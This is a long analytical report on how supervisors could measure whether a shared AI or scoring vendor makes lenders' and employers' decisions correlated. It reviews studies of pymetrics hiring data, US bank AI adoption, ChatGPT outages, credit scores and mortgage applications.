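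Tests on language models have produced conflicting results on whether models from the same provider are more correlated. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more correlated between models with the same provider, the same base architecture or similar sizes. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even across providers. Ross and colleagues ran a similar regression on their 21 pairs of trading models. The pairs' average score on general capability tests strongly predicted the correlation of their residuals (p = 0.001 or less), but sharing a provider did not (p = 0.39 with one capability measure and 0.28 with the other).

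Those p-values are weak evidence that providers don't matter, because 21 pairs from seven models contain much less information than 21 independent observations. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model would lower the correlation in all six. In a market of 20 lenders, each lender would affect 19 of the 190 pairs. Ordinary standard errors don't account for this overlap and are usually too small. The supervisor should instead cluster the errors by firm, which allows the errors of any two pairs that share a firm to be related.

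Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few firms. A simple alternative is to shuffle the vendor labels among the firms many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the real ones do. If four of eight lenders share a vendor, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/70, or about 1.4%.

Neither technique helps if the vendor's clients were already alike. Vendors specialise, so one that designs its product for small mortgage lenders will mostly have them as clients. Similar firms also hire from each other, take advice from the same consultants and look for vendors with experience in their sector. In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, most of the 156 employers were in North America and most had annual revenues of at least $5 billion. Such firms might agree about applicants even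 without a vendor.

Suppose that without a shared vendor, the decisions of similar lenders have a correlation of 0.25 and those of dissimilar lenders 0.10, and that sharing a vendor adds 0.05 to either. If 80% of the pairs that share a vendor are similar, against 20% of other pairs, the average correlation will be 0.27 for pairs that share a vendor and 0.13 for the rest. The raw gap of 0.14 is nearly three times the vendor's true effect. The supervisor can reduce this bias by comparing pairs of the same type, such as two regional lenders that share a vendor and two that don't. It can't match the firms on similarities it has no data about, such as their appetite for risk.

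Bommasani and colleagues compared whole markets instead of pairs, using pymetrics's recommendations and an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, most of which probably did not use pymetrics. Systemic rejection was close to the independence baseline in the experiment but higher at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be distinctive to centralised assessment by one provider.

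But Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing to each employer, so the employers had few differences in quality to agree about, while real applicants to pymetrics's clients presumably varied a great deal. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and they acknowledge that this affects their finding. The experiment also counted callbacks for entry-level jobs, while the pymetrics data recorded software recommendations for jobs up to director level. Since the invented résumés did not repeat exactly, the researchers had to treat those with the same name and characteristics but different addresses as one person.

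Pairs with different vendors are not always a clean comparison group. Two vendors may adapt the same foundation model, which would raise the correlation in the comparison group and make the vendor's effect look too small. The layout of a form can also align decisions. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) describes 12 matched pairs of simulated markets, each with 15 language models acting as borrowers. In one market of each pair, all the borrowers saw three possible actions in the same order, and in the other the six possible orders were spread among them. When everyone saw the same order, the market's debt moved towards the action at the top of the list. The matched markets differed only in the order of the actions, so the shift can be attributed to that order. In real markets, a supervisor that recorded only which model each firm used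 would miss this cause.

### Kikuchi's study of US banks

In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) concludes that the US banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". The study starts with 809 bank holding companies and uses a spatial model, a regression in which each bank's results can depend on those of its neighbours. It tests whether a bank is more profitable when similar banks adopt generative AI. In the model, a bank whose peers had all adopted AI would have a return on equity about 0.7 percentage points higher than one whose peers had not. For the largest quarter of banks, the difference was 3.1 points. Kikuchi argues that banks linked in this way could fail together if a widely used model went wrong.

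Kikuchi's study has no variable for a bank's vendor or its decisions. It counts a bank as an adopter if the bank's regulatory filings mention any of a list of terms that ranges from "ChatGPT" to "digital transformation". The strength of the link between two banks depends on how similar their total assets are or how close their headquarters are, whether or not they use the same software or AI model.

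Profitability is also a poor measure of whether banks make similar decisions, because two banks can become more profitable in the same quarter by lending to entirely different people. Banks of similar size tend to have similar customers and funding, so changes in interest rates may affect them in similar ways. The model allows for permanent differences between banks and for shocks that affect all banks equally, but not for shocks that affect large banks differently from small ones. Kikuchi attributes the profitability result to banks learning from their peers' experience with AI, which could happen even if they refuse entirely different applicants.

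Kikuchi's reported numbers are also inconsistent. The estimates based on distance between headquarters are marked as statistically significant but are only 1.4 and 1.2 standard errors from zero. Kikuchi describes an estimation sample of 126 banks with complete data, 41 of them adopters. Those 126 banks could supply at most 4,032 observations over the study's 32 quarters, but the results tables list 24,270.

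Kikuchi does write down an equation that would answer the question:

correlation of i's and j's decisions = baseline + δ × (i uses AI) × (j uses AI) × (overlap between their vendors)

The baseline covers common causes such as interest rates, and δ is the vendor's effect. But the study never estimates δ, and Kikuchi acknowledges that the network reflects asset similarity, not actual vendor relationships. Estimating δ would require a list of each bank's vendors and a record of its decisions. Few supervisors could supply these. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that only a limited number of the financial authorities that responded to a survey were collecting data on AI-related market correlations.

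### When a firm adopts or drops a vendor

A supervisor that knows when a firm adopted a vendor can compare the firm with its own past, which removes the effect of any permanent similarity between the vendor's clients. Suppose lenders A, B and C already use a vendor and lender E adopts it in June. E's average correlation with the other three rises from 0.15 to 0.32. Over the same months, the three lenders' correlation with lender F, which changed nothing, rises from 0.15 to 0.20, perhaps because a weaker economy has made the riskiest applicants more obvious to everyone. Subtracting the second rise (0.05) from the first (0.17) gives an estimated vendor effect of 0.12. This difference-in-differences design assumes that E's correlation with A, B and C would also have risen by 0.05 if E had not adopted the vendor.

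Whatever leads a firm to adopt a vendor may also bring its decisions closer to its competitors'. A lender might buy a new score because its losses are rising, or as part of an overhaul in which it also replaces its head of credit and tightens its rules. Supervisors should therefore check whether the firms' correlations were already changing before the adoption. A similar check in Kikuchi's study found that, by the quarter before adopters first mentioned AI, their return on equity was already about 3 points lower than their synthetic comparison group's. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted this existing decline as part of AI's effect. Kikuchi also found that adopters were generally more profitable than other banks, which the paper attributes to strong banks adopting AI first.

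Even a well-identified rise in correlation need not mean that firms share the vendor's mistakes. Suppose better tools let the two lenders that decide independently refuse every high-risk applicant and only 11.1% of the others. Each lender still refuses 20% of all applicants, but the share refused by both rises to 11.1%, and phi rises from 0.25 to 0.44 because the lenders are right more often. A supervisor concerned about shared mistakes should therefore repeat the comparison within groups of similar risk.

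A forced withdrawal of an AI tool avoids the problem that firms choose when to adopt it. In 2023 Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, but analysts outside Italy who covered the same Italian companies kept their access. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares the two groups and finds that the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than the foreign analysts during the ban. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate and relied more on industry-specific information.

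Analysts who rely on the same industry information when they don't have the tool might well agree more than they would with it. Removing the vendor therefore does not necessarily make firms' decisions independent, because the result depends on what firms use instead.

### Outages and updates

An outage can remove a tool from all its users at once, for reasons that usually have nothing to do with their decisions. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied stock trading using eight major ChatGPT outages that occurred during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, averaging about two hours. They fell on different days and at different times, so the usual daily pattern of trading was unlikely to explain the results. The researchers also checked news reports to make sure that no other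 services had failed at the same times.

Trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, by roughly 10% of average volume according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. The decline became marked only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place trades. It was larger for companies with news just before or during the outage and for companies with more short-term institutional shareholders. Price movements also became smaller, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading.

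The study shows that many investors depended on one AI tool, but not that the tool made them trade alike. Trading volume would have fallen during outages even if half of ChatGPT's users had been buying on its advice and half selling. *WashU Olin's ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that comes closer to showing that ChatGPT made investors trade alike. After its release, small investors' trades began to follow the sentiment that AI detected in the market, and they stopped doing so during outages.

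Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) applied the outage design to co-movement. It compared 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the five previous trading days, using five-minute data for 2,340 stocks. It measured co-movement as the share of the variation in stock returns that a single common pattern could explain. Across the market, this share fell from 17.0% at normal times to 11.4% during outages, and within industries it fell from 20.8% to 14.1%. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, and volatility specific to individual companies fell by 12.1%. When the outage times were shifted to the previous day, trading did not fall significantly, as one would expect if the outages were the cause.

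The results suggest that ChatGPT makes small investors trade in step, but they are based on stock returns rather than individual investors' records. Returns reflect everyone's trades, including those of professionals, and Xiaoxue He could not see who had used ChatGPT or what it had told them. Small investors also traded about 6% less during outages, and less frequent trading can by itself make five-minute returns look less correlated. The evidence is also limited because there were only 21 outages, however many stocks the study covered.

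Users can also switch tools during an outage. Xiaoxue He points out that investors who turned to a competitor would make the estimates too low. According to Lee, Cheng made the related point that large financial institutions usually have several AI tools. An outage at one provider therefore gives an incomplete picture of how much these institutions rely on AI in general. That matters less to a supervisor interested in one vendor, but if the replacement gives similar advice, the correlation may hardly change during the outage.

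An outage also affects only decisions that need the vendor at that moment. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages at 30 providers and compared it with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its normal level, but their existing programs kept trading as usual. Similarly, an outage would not affect a lender that runs a vendor's scorecard on its own computers. The lender's decisions could match those of every other client while the vendor's servers were down, and a supervisor that relied on outages would wrongly conclude that the vendor had no influence.

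When a vendor updates its model, the supervisor can look for the model's influence by comparing clients' refusal rates just before and just after the update, and doing the same for firms that do not use the vendor. Suppose five clients each assess 1,000 applicants in the week before an update and 1,000 in the week after, and their refusal rates rise from 20% to 23%. For a single client, the standard error of the change is about 1.8 points, so the rise could easily be chance. For the five together, it is about 0.8 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If refusal rates did not change at lenders that do not use the vendor, a change in the economy is an unlikely explanation too.

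This design assumes that nothing else affected the vendor's clients in the same week. A vendor might update its model because the market had changed, or release the update on the day a new lending rule took effect. Clients may also install the update on different days. This helps if the supervisor has the dates, because each firm's refusals should jump after its own installation, but without the dates a sharp jump will look like a gradual drift. The design also measures only the effect of changing versions. If the old and new versions refused the same people, refusals would not change on the day of the update, even if the vendor had determined every client's decisions for years.

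### Replaying old cases

If the vendor has kept its old versions, the supervisor can have the same past applicants scored with the old and new models. The applicants, the economy and the credit files are identical in both runs, so they cannot explain any difference. Suppose the vendor does this for 10,000 past applicants and applies the cut-offs of five clients. If all five clients would refuse the same 600 people with the old version and the same 900 with the new one, the update is responsible for the additional 300.

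Some of those 300 may come from a stricter model rather than greater agreement. To separate the two, the supervisor can adjust the cut-offs so that each client refuses as many people as it did under the old version. If the number falls back to 600, the update made the clients stricter without making them agree more. If it stays near 900, the new version has concentrated refusals on the same people.

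Bommasani and colleagues used replay to ask what would have happened if people had applied more widely. Pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of 1,000 past applicants, but could score only 939 of the applicants because its systems had changed. Replay worked because the models always gave the same score for the same stored results. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a supervisor would need to run each case several times and compare the averages.

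To estimate a vendor's whole effect, and not just that of an update, the supervisor would need to replay the cases through whatever each firm would have used instead. The obvious candidate is the firm's previous scorecard, if the firm still has it. But a scorecard that is several years old may be less accurate than what the firm would be using by now, so it could make the lenders look more independent than they would have been without the vendor.

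Also, replay reproduces only the model's recommendations, not the lenders' decisions. If staff at one lender often overrule the model and staff at another never do, the lenders' decisions will be less correlated than the replay suggests. The supervisor can check this by comparing the replayed recommendations with the decisions in the lenders' files.

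## What did the largest study of one hiring vendor find?

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues use one vendor's records of the same people at many firms, the kind of data a supervisor would need to measure same-person correlation directly. The records cover 4,197,168 applications, all screened by the vendor pymetrics, that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each record gives the date, the position, the employer, the model that scored the applicant, the score, and an anonymous ID that stays the same when the person applies elsewhere. The evidence on correlation comes from the 534,180 people who applied to more than one position.

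### From games to recommendations

Each applicant played 12 or 16 of pymetrics's games, which were meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. One game used balloon-popping to gauge risk tolerance. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, so pymetrics could reuse a person's results for 330 days, during which the person could not play again.

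For each position, a model turned these results into a score between 0 and 1. With the standard cut-off of 0.5, 58.2% of applicants to the average position received a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues count every "do not recommend" as a rejection, because recruiters were unlikely to look further at those applicants.

The models differed in how much weight they gave to each part of a person's results. Two models with similar weights would reject mostly the same people, even at employers that had nothing else in common.

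Forty-two models served more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers, about 1% of all possible pairs. The true number may be higher, since pymetrics may have filed one model under several IDs. Two pymetrics clients give an applicant the same score only if they share a model, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, wrote that a person who applies to two of them is "getting the same score, twice". Very few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the correlation across employers must come from different models that score the same results in similar ways.

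### Rejections across real applications

Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% received none. Positions rejected 41.8% of applicants on average. If each position had independently rejected that share, about 3% of people would have been rejected by all four positions and 0.02% by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful independence baseline using the positions each person actually applied to, and the observed rate was higher than this baseline at every number of applications. The chi-square statistic for the gap was 18,481, which rules out chance. But the statistic also grows with the number of people, so it is a poor measure of how strong the correlation is.

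Most news reports quoted the figure for ten positions, but it represents only about 21 people, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 2.6% to 6.1%. It probably also overstates the correlation, because people who find a job stop applying. The same bias is weaker here than in the earlier example of borrowers who stop at the first approval, because a recommendation from pymetrics was not a job offer.

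A second problem, which matters more to a supervisor interested in firms, is that Bommasani and colleagues counted positions rather than employers. The average employer in the data had 11 positions. Someone who applied for four jobs at one bank could be among the 10% even if no other employer assessed them. A single model may have scored them for all four jobs, since pymetrics used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions. To measure correlation between firms, the supervisor would have to count the employers each person applied to and how many of them rejected the person for every job they sought there.

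The application dates could help show where the correlation comes from. A supervisor could compare pairs of applications that one person made within 330 days, which relied on the same game results, with pairs that straddled a retake. If the outcomes agreed less often across a retake, the difference would estimate the effect of reusing one set of results. Any remaining agreement would come from the applicant's lasting traits and the similarity of the models. The comparison would work best for pairs only slightly more or less than 330 days apart, because people also change over time.

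### A simulation with 495 models

When pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant received recommendations from 52 models, or 11%.

If the 495 models had been independent and had each recommended about half of the applicants, nearly everyone would have received between 210 and 285 recommendations. An applicant with 52 is far outside that range. If this person had applied to ten of the models at random, the chance of getting no recommendations would have been about a third. With 25 models, it would still have been about 6%.

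Applicants don't realistically apply to 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each applicant, they started with the models that had actually scored the person. They then added every model that had scored anyone else who shared one of those models, assuming that people who apply for the same job have similar interests and constraints. This raised the average number of available models from 1.23 to 145. They drew a fixed number of models at random from each person's set and checked whether all of them had rejected the person. It took 25 applications for the share of people rejected by every model to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

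The simulation is better evidence of correlation than the real applications. The researchers decided how many models scored each person, so the results didn't depend on whether people stop applying once they find a job. No model scored the same person more than once, so a single model could not produce several rejections for that person.

The published figures are also enough for a rough estimate of the pairwise correlation. Ten independent applications bring the risk of failing everywhere just below 0.1% if each model rejects about half of applicants, since 0.5¹⁰ is 0.098%. In the beta-binomial model, where people differ in how likely any firm is to reject them, a rejection rate of one half and a pairwise correlation of 0.1 give the following results:

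| | Independent models | Correlation of 0.1 | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at all 4 positions | 6.3% | 10.2% | 10% (real applications) |
| Failed at all 10 positions | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4% (real applications) |
| Applications needed to bring the risk below 0.1% | 10 | 23 | 25 (simulation) |

A correlation of 0.1 fits the simulation and the results for people who applied to four positions. Among people who applied to ten, it predicts only a third of the cases where all ten applications failed. One possible explanation is that the people who kept applying were those whom employers kept rejecting. The 0.1 estimate depends on rounded figures and on the assumed rejection rate. If that rate were 41.8%, the correlation would have to be about 0.22 to produce the 10% figure. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes rejection from all ten positions about 13 times as likely as it would be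 if the decisions were independent.

### Race and the problem of pooled figures

The researchers also tested the models for racial bias with the four-fifths rule. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group only if it failed that test and the gap was statistically significant.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But when the researchers tested the positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 25.9% of applications from Black people went to such positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how pooling can hide this. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance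 jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average.

Earlier audits had been more favourable. Wilson et al. (2021) audited pymetrics with its cooperation and found that its software applied the fairness checks it advertised, which included abandoning a model if no version could pass. But a model can pass such a check during training and still produce a disparity among later applicants. The *Summary of Bias Audit Results* from Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, describes an audit of the same product for New York City's Local Law 144. The auditor, BABL AI, concluded that applicants of different races had "nearly equal chances" of advancing. If that audit pooled positions, as the city's guidance appears to allow, its conclusion is compatible with the disparities at individual positions.

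Race explains very little of the correlation between positions. If every position had the pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points between Black and white applicants, that gap would produce a pairwise correlation of at most about 0.003, while the estimated total is 0.1 or more. Most of the people whom pymetrics's models repeatedly rejected must have had something else in common, so removing every racial disparity would have left nearly all of the correlation in place.

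### Does the comparison with invented applicants hold up?

Correlated rejections would be unremarkable if employers without a common vendor produced them too, so Bommasani and colleagues examined data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a study that used 83,000 fictitious applications. Kline, Rose and Walters chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 companies, with each company's jobs in different counties, and sent most jobs four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers also randomly varied sex, age, education, club memberships and pronouns. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days.

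The independence baseline fitted these data very well (chi-square = 20.05, p = 0.69). A lack of data does not explain the close fit. Among the 3,829 reconstructed applicants with ten or more applications, about 67 heard from no employer, and the baseline predicts about 65.

However, the design of the experiment almost guaranteed this result, because the traits that Kline and colleagues varied among the invented applicants had little effect on whether employers contacted them. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, being over 40 lowered it by 0.6 points, and sex and an associate degree had practically no effect. If every employer had applied exactly the same racial penalty, the share of applicants whom ten employers all ignored would have risen from 6.39% to 6.44%. No test on a few thousand applicants could detect such a small difference.

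Reconstructing applicants by matching résumés on name and personal traits weakened the comparison further, because Kline and colleagues had assigned work histories and schools separately for each application. The "same" applicant could have a restaurant job on one résumé and a shop job on the next. If employers had agreed on which work histories they preferred, the matching would have hidden that agreement.

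The experiment also excluded the kind of rejection that pymetrics produces. When a company required a personality test or another assessment, Kline and colleagues filled in the answers so that the applicant would pass. Even if half of the companies had bought their tests from one vendor, the tests could not have led them to reject the same people.

The comparison shows that large employers' responses to names and the other traits on which Bommasani and colleagues matched applicants are not strongly correlated. It cannot show how often unconnected employers reject the same real applicants, who differ in experience, skill and the quality of their applications. A fairer test would follow real people who applied to several employers with unrelated vendors. Sending the same set of résumés to many companies would also help, if the résumés varied widely in quality.

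### What the study leaves open

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether the people who failed everywhere would have done the jobs well, or test how accurately the models predicted success at work. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that their paper contains no causal evidence. She advised employers to let a random selection of applicants past the screen, whatever their scores, and see how they do. If several clients of one vendor did this, a supervisor would have a measure of quality and could compare the performance of people the tool would have rejected everywhere with that of others.

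The researchers also did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired, and recruiters may have overruled the tool. The paper cites research on positions with fewer applications, where employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. If recruiters at pymetrics's clients had done the same, independently of one another, the share of people rejected for four positions would have fallen from the 10% whom the tool failed to between 2% and 5%. Recruiters with more than 2,000 applications to sort probably overruled the tool less often.

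The findings also come from one vendor with an unusual method. Résumé-screening tools might produce more correlation, because applicants tend to send much the same résumé everywhere, or less, because each employer's job description would affect the score. The data end in December 2022, before employers could use the language models that many newer screening tools rely on.

Harver did not respond to a request for comment from *Fortune*, which published Lichtenberg's article. When the researchers presented the paper at a conference in June, they did not yet know what caused the disparities, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026).

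### The data agreement

Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily. Under the contract, which the paper reproduces, the company could not edit or veto the findings. It had 30 days to review each publication and could demand only the removal of confidential information or a further delay of up to 30 days to file a patent. If the findings were negative, it could start to fix the problem during the review and have the publication describe its efforts. The contract named outcome homogenization, the tendency of the same people to get the same result everywhere, as a subject of the research, so Pymetrics knew in advance that the researchers would look for it.

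The researchers could not share the data or try to identify anyone in it. Their access ran until 31 December 2025, and they had to delete the data within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Unless the parties extended the agreement, no outside researcher can now repeat the analysis, count rejections by employer or check the effect of a retake without Harver's permission. A supervisor with legal powers to demand the records would not need that permission, but could get them only if Harver has kept them.

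### What the researchers recommend

Bommasani and colleagues make four recommendations to policymakers:

1. Auditors should test for adverse impact at each position. This would catch disparities that pooling hides, but it leaves small positions unexamined. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough Black applicants who had stated their race for the researchers to include them.

2. Employment agencies should watch for people who fail everywhere. The researchers suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' databases, which often already link one person's results at many employers. Where privacy rules prevent this, agencies could monitor how long people take to find work. That would be a very blunt instrument, because the length of job searches depends on the economy far more than on any one vendor.

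3. Agencies should find out how many employers use the same algorithms. Apart from the risk to applicants, the researchers worry that competing employers could end up pooling their data through a common vendor and competing less for staff.

4. Legislators should consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. The model is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which obliges online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to do so.

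The fourth recommendation is partly a response to the study's own possible effects. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing records voluntarily or asking applicants about their race.

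## How do credit and compliance decisions change the measurement?

Employers rarely look up an applicant in a shared file before they decide, but lenders nearly always do. In the United States, lenders buy records of people's debts and payments, or scores calculated from those records, from three nationwide credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). Lenders' decisions were therefore correlated long before anyone sold them AI, so a supervisor has to measure a vendor's effect against that existing correlation. In compliance, where banks look for money launderers, sanctioned people and false identities, the main difficulty is that nobody records the cases the banks miss.

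### Shared files and shared scores

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, measured how closely rival credit scores agree in its *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012). The three credit bureaus each supplied 200,000 files with several scores per file, including one from FICO, the dominant vendor, and one from VantageScore, the bureaus' joint venture. The CFPB converted the scores to percentiles, because the vendors use different scales, and found a correlation of 0.90 between the two.

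Suppose one lender refuses everyone with a FICO score below 620 and another refuses the bottom quarter of people by VantageScore. By the CFPB's figures, the first would refuse 27% of people, the second 24%, and both would refuse 21%. If lenders with those refusal rates decided independently, both would refuse 6.5%. The phi correlation between their decisions is about 0.77, even though they use different vendors, and it is almost the same with a FICO cut-off of 740. If the second lender switched to FICO with the first lender's cut-off, phi would rise to 1. Sharing the vendor would account for 0.23 of that correlation, but a supervisor that compared the lenders with the independence baseline would attribute all of it to the vendor.

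Real lenders agree less than this, because they add their own information and may buy files from different bureaus, which don't hold identical records.

FICO accounted for over 90% of the scores sold to firms in 2010, according to a consulting firm's estimate that the CFPB cites. That implies a concentration index (the sum of squared market shares) of at least 0.81. But FICO had more than 49 scoring models, so two of its clients may have used different ones.

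The mortgage market was more uniform until recently. The Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (April 2026) announced the first new score models in decades for loans that the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy. Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026) lets a lender choose either the older Classic FICO score or VantageScore 4.0. A lender that chooses VantageScore must request it from all three bureaus, so the switch changes the formula but not the source of the data. National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* reports VantageScore's claim that its model was the only score on more than 9% of the mortgages the two companies securitized between May and August.

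This change lets supervisors compare lenders before and after they switch vendors. Supervisors can also compare the scores themselves, because since July 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published loan-level data with three different scores for the same mortgages, according to the consultancy Milliman. They should again use percentiles, because the same numerical cut-off can exclude quite different shares of people depending on the score. In Milliman's *Cracking the tape*, Classic FICO scores peak at around 790–800, while VantageScores have a second peak at 700–730.

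These data include only loans that lenders made, which leaves out many of the applicants for whom the scores matter most. This may help explain why Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, which VantageScore hosts on its website, found that the two scores put only about 1% of loans in materially different risk classes. In the CFPB's broader sample, FICO and VantageScore put 27% of people in different credit-quality bands.

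### How much do lenders' decisions overlap?

Michelangeli, Peydró and Sette (2021), in *Borrower versus Bank Channels in Lending*, sent fictitious mortgage applications to 21 banks through a large Italian online broker that held each bank's lending rules. They created 11,520 applications by varying the applicant's income, age and job and the terms of the loan, and submitted the full set to every bank in October 2014 and again in September 2016. On average, the banks gave preliminary approval to 43% of the applications.

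Differences between applications explained 29.4% of the variation in approvals, and differences between banks explained 28.5%. These figures imply an average pairwise correlation of roughly 0.4 between banks' decisions. The 29.4% is approximately the average covariance between two banks' decisions on the same application, as a share of total variance. Dividing it by the share of variance that remains after removing differences in how strict the banks are gives 0.294 / (1 − 0.285) = 0.41.

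The applicants' credit histories played no part in that correlation, since the broker did not ask for them at this stage. We also do not know whether any of the banks had bought their rules from the same supplier. The result also depends on the mix of invented applicants, although Michelangeli and colleagues found very similar results after weighting the applications to represent the Italian population.

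The banks agreed more closely on price. The interest rate differed by 1.2 percentage points between the first and third quartiles of applications, but by only 0.15 points between the first and third quartiles of banks. Part of the difference across applications arose because some applicants asked for fixed rates and others for variable ones.

A yes-or-no table would miss this agreement, as well as cases where a vendor's score leads every lender to approve someone at a very high interest rate. To include price, a supervisor can apply the residual method described earlier to lenders' interest rates, adjusting for the loan's terms as well as the applicant's risk. But this requires offers from several lenders to the same person, and most borrowers end up with only one mortgage. Credit cards are easier because many people hold several. If a vendor lowered a customer's score in March, the supervisor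 could look for cuts in that customer's credit limits at several card companies over the following weeks.

### Using credit-bureau enquiries to find repeat applicants

A credit bureau logs an enquiry whenever a lender asks for someone's file, so it already has a record of much of who applied where. *Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2024) linked these logs to US mortgage data and counted each borrower's enquiries in the 45 days before the final application. The average was 5.5 enquiries for applications and 2.6 for completed loans.

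Applicants with more enquiries were less likely to get approval, even though lenders could not see their other recent applications. Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues explain this with a model in which every lender gets an imperfect signal of the applicant's ability to repay. In this model, an applicant refused by one lender is more likely to be refused by the next, even when no vendor is involved.

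The supervisor would need the bureau's own log instead of the credit reports that lenders see because, according to the CFPB, those reports show mortgage lenders' checks within a 45-day window as a single enquiry. The log also contains enquiries about other kinds of credit, although more than 80% of all enquiries in the month before a mortgage concerned mortgages.

An enquiry shows that someone applied but not what the lender decided. Spain's central bank can partly fill this gap because it records both business loans and banks' requests for information about potential borrowers. In *Credit Supply and Monetary Policy*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) matched the requests from 2002 to 2008 with the loans that followed, giving them 2.3 million applications. This let them compare different banks' decisions on the same firm in the same month, so the firm's quality could not explain any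 difference. They found that firms that were initially refused could not make up the lost credit by applying to other banks, especially when interest rates were high or growth was low.

If the supervisor also knew each bank's vendor, it could use the same records to compare pairs of banks with and without a common vendor. But a request that didn't lead to a loan wasn't always refused. If two banks offer a firm a loan and it takes one, the register shows one apparent acceptance and one apparent refusal. Phi would then be too low, and could be negative for banks that always agreed. It is safer to count firms that approached several banks within a few days and got no loan from any of them, though some of those firms will have changed their minds about borrowing.

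### Selective labels

Lenders see repayment only on the loans they make, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses 2012 data from the online lender LendingClub, with 53,367 loans whose repayment is known and 337,277 rejected applications without an outcome. Models that look accurate on approved applicants may do worse on other applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented the accuracy and fairness of credit algorithms.

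Correlation makes the problem worse because it leaves a supervisor with less evidence of whether the lenders are right. If one lender refuses someone and another accepts them, the second lender's records show whether the first was wrong. No lender has such records for people whom every lender refuses. In the earlier example of five lenders, a pairwise correlation of 0.3 made the group refused by all five about 70 times as large in one model and nearly 190 times as large in the other.

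The most reliable remedy for missing outcomes is to lend to everyone for a while. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a platform that approved every application for three weeks to see who repaid. Few lenders would accept the losses. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead corrects for the missing outcomes by using the assignment of cases to different decision-makers. That approach needs decision-makers who disagree, so a shared vendor could remove the variation it relies on.

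Mansouri instead limits how much refused applicants could differ from accepted ones. Suppose half of the accepted applicants of a certain type repaid, and the supervisor assumes that the odds of repayment for refused applicants of that type differ by a factor of at most two. Then between one third and two thirds of the refused applicants would have repaid. The factor is a judgement that the lenders' records cannot confirm, but the supervisor can rely on it less by tracing some refused applicants' outcomes. In tests where Mansouri hid known repayments, revealing the most informative 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about a model's largest errors, compared with 16% for a random choice.

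### Four language models and real mortgage applications

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, had four small open language models assess real US mortgage applications. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires lenders to report their applications, and the data include standard codes for the reasons behind each denial. The study used applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each application had a copy that differed only in the area's relative income and minority share, which were taken from a similar majority-White area in the same city region. Each model assessed 8,373 pairs under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 assessments.

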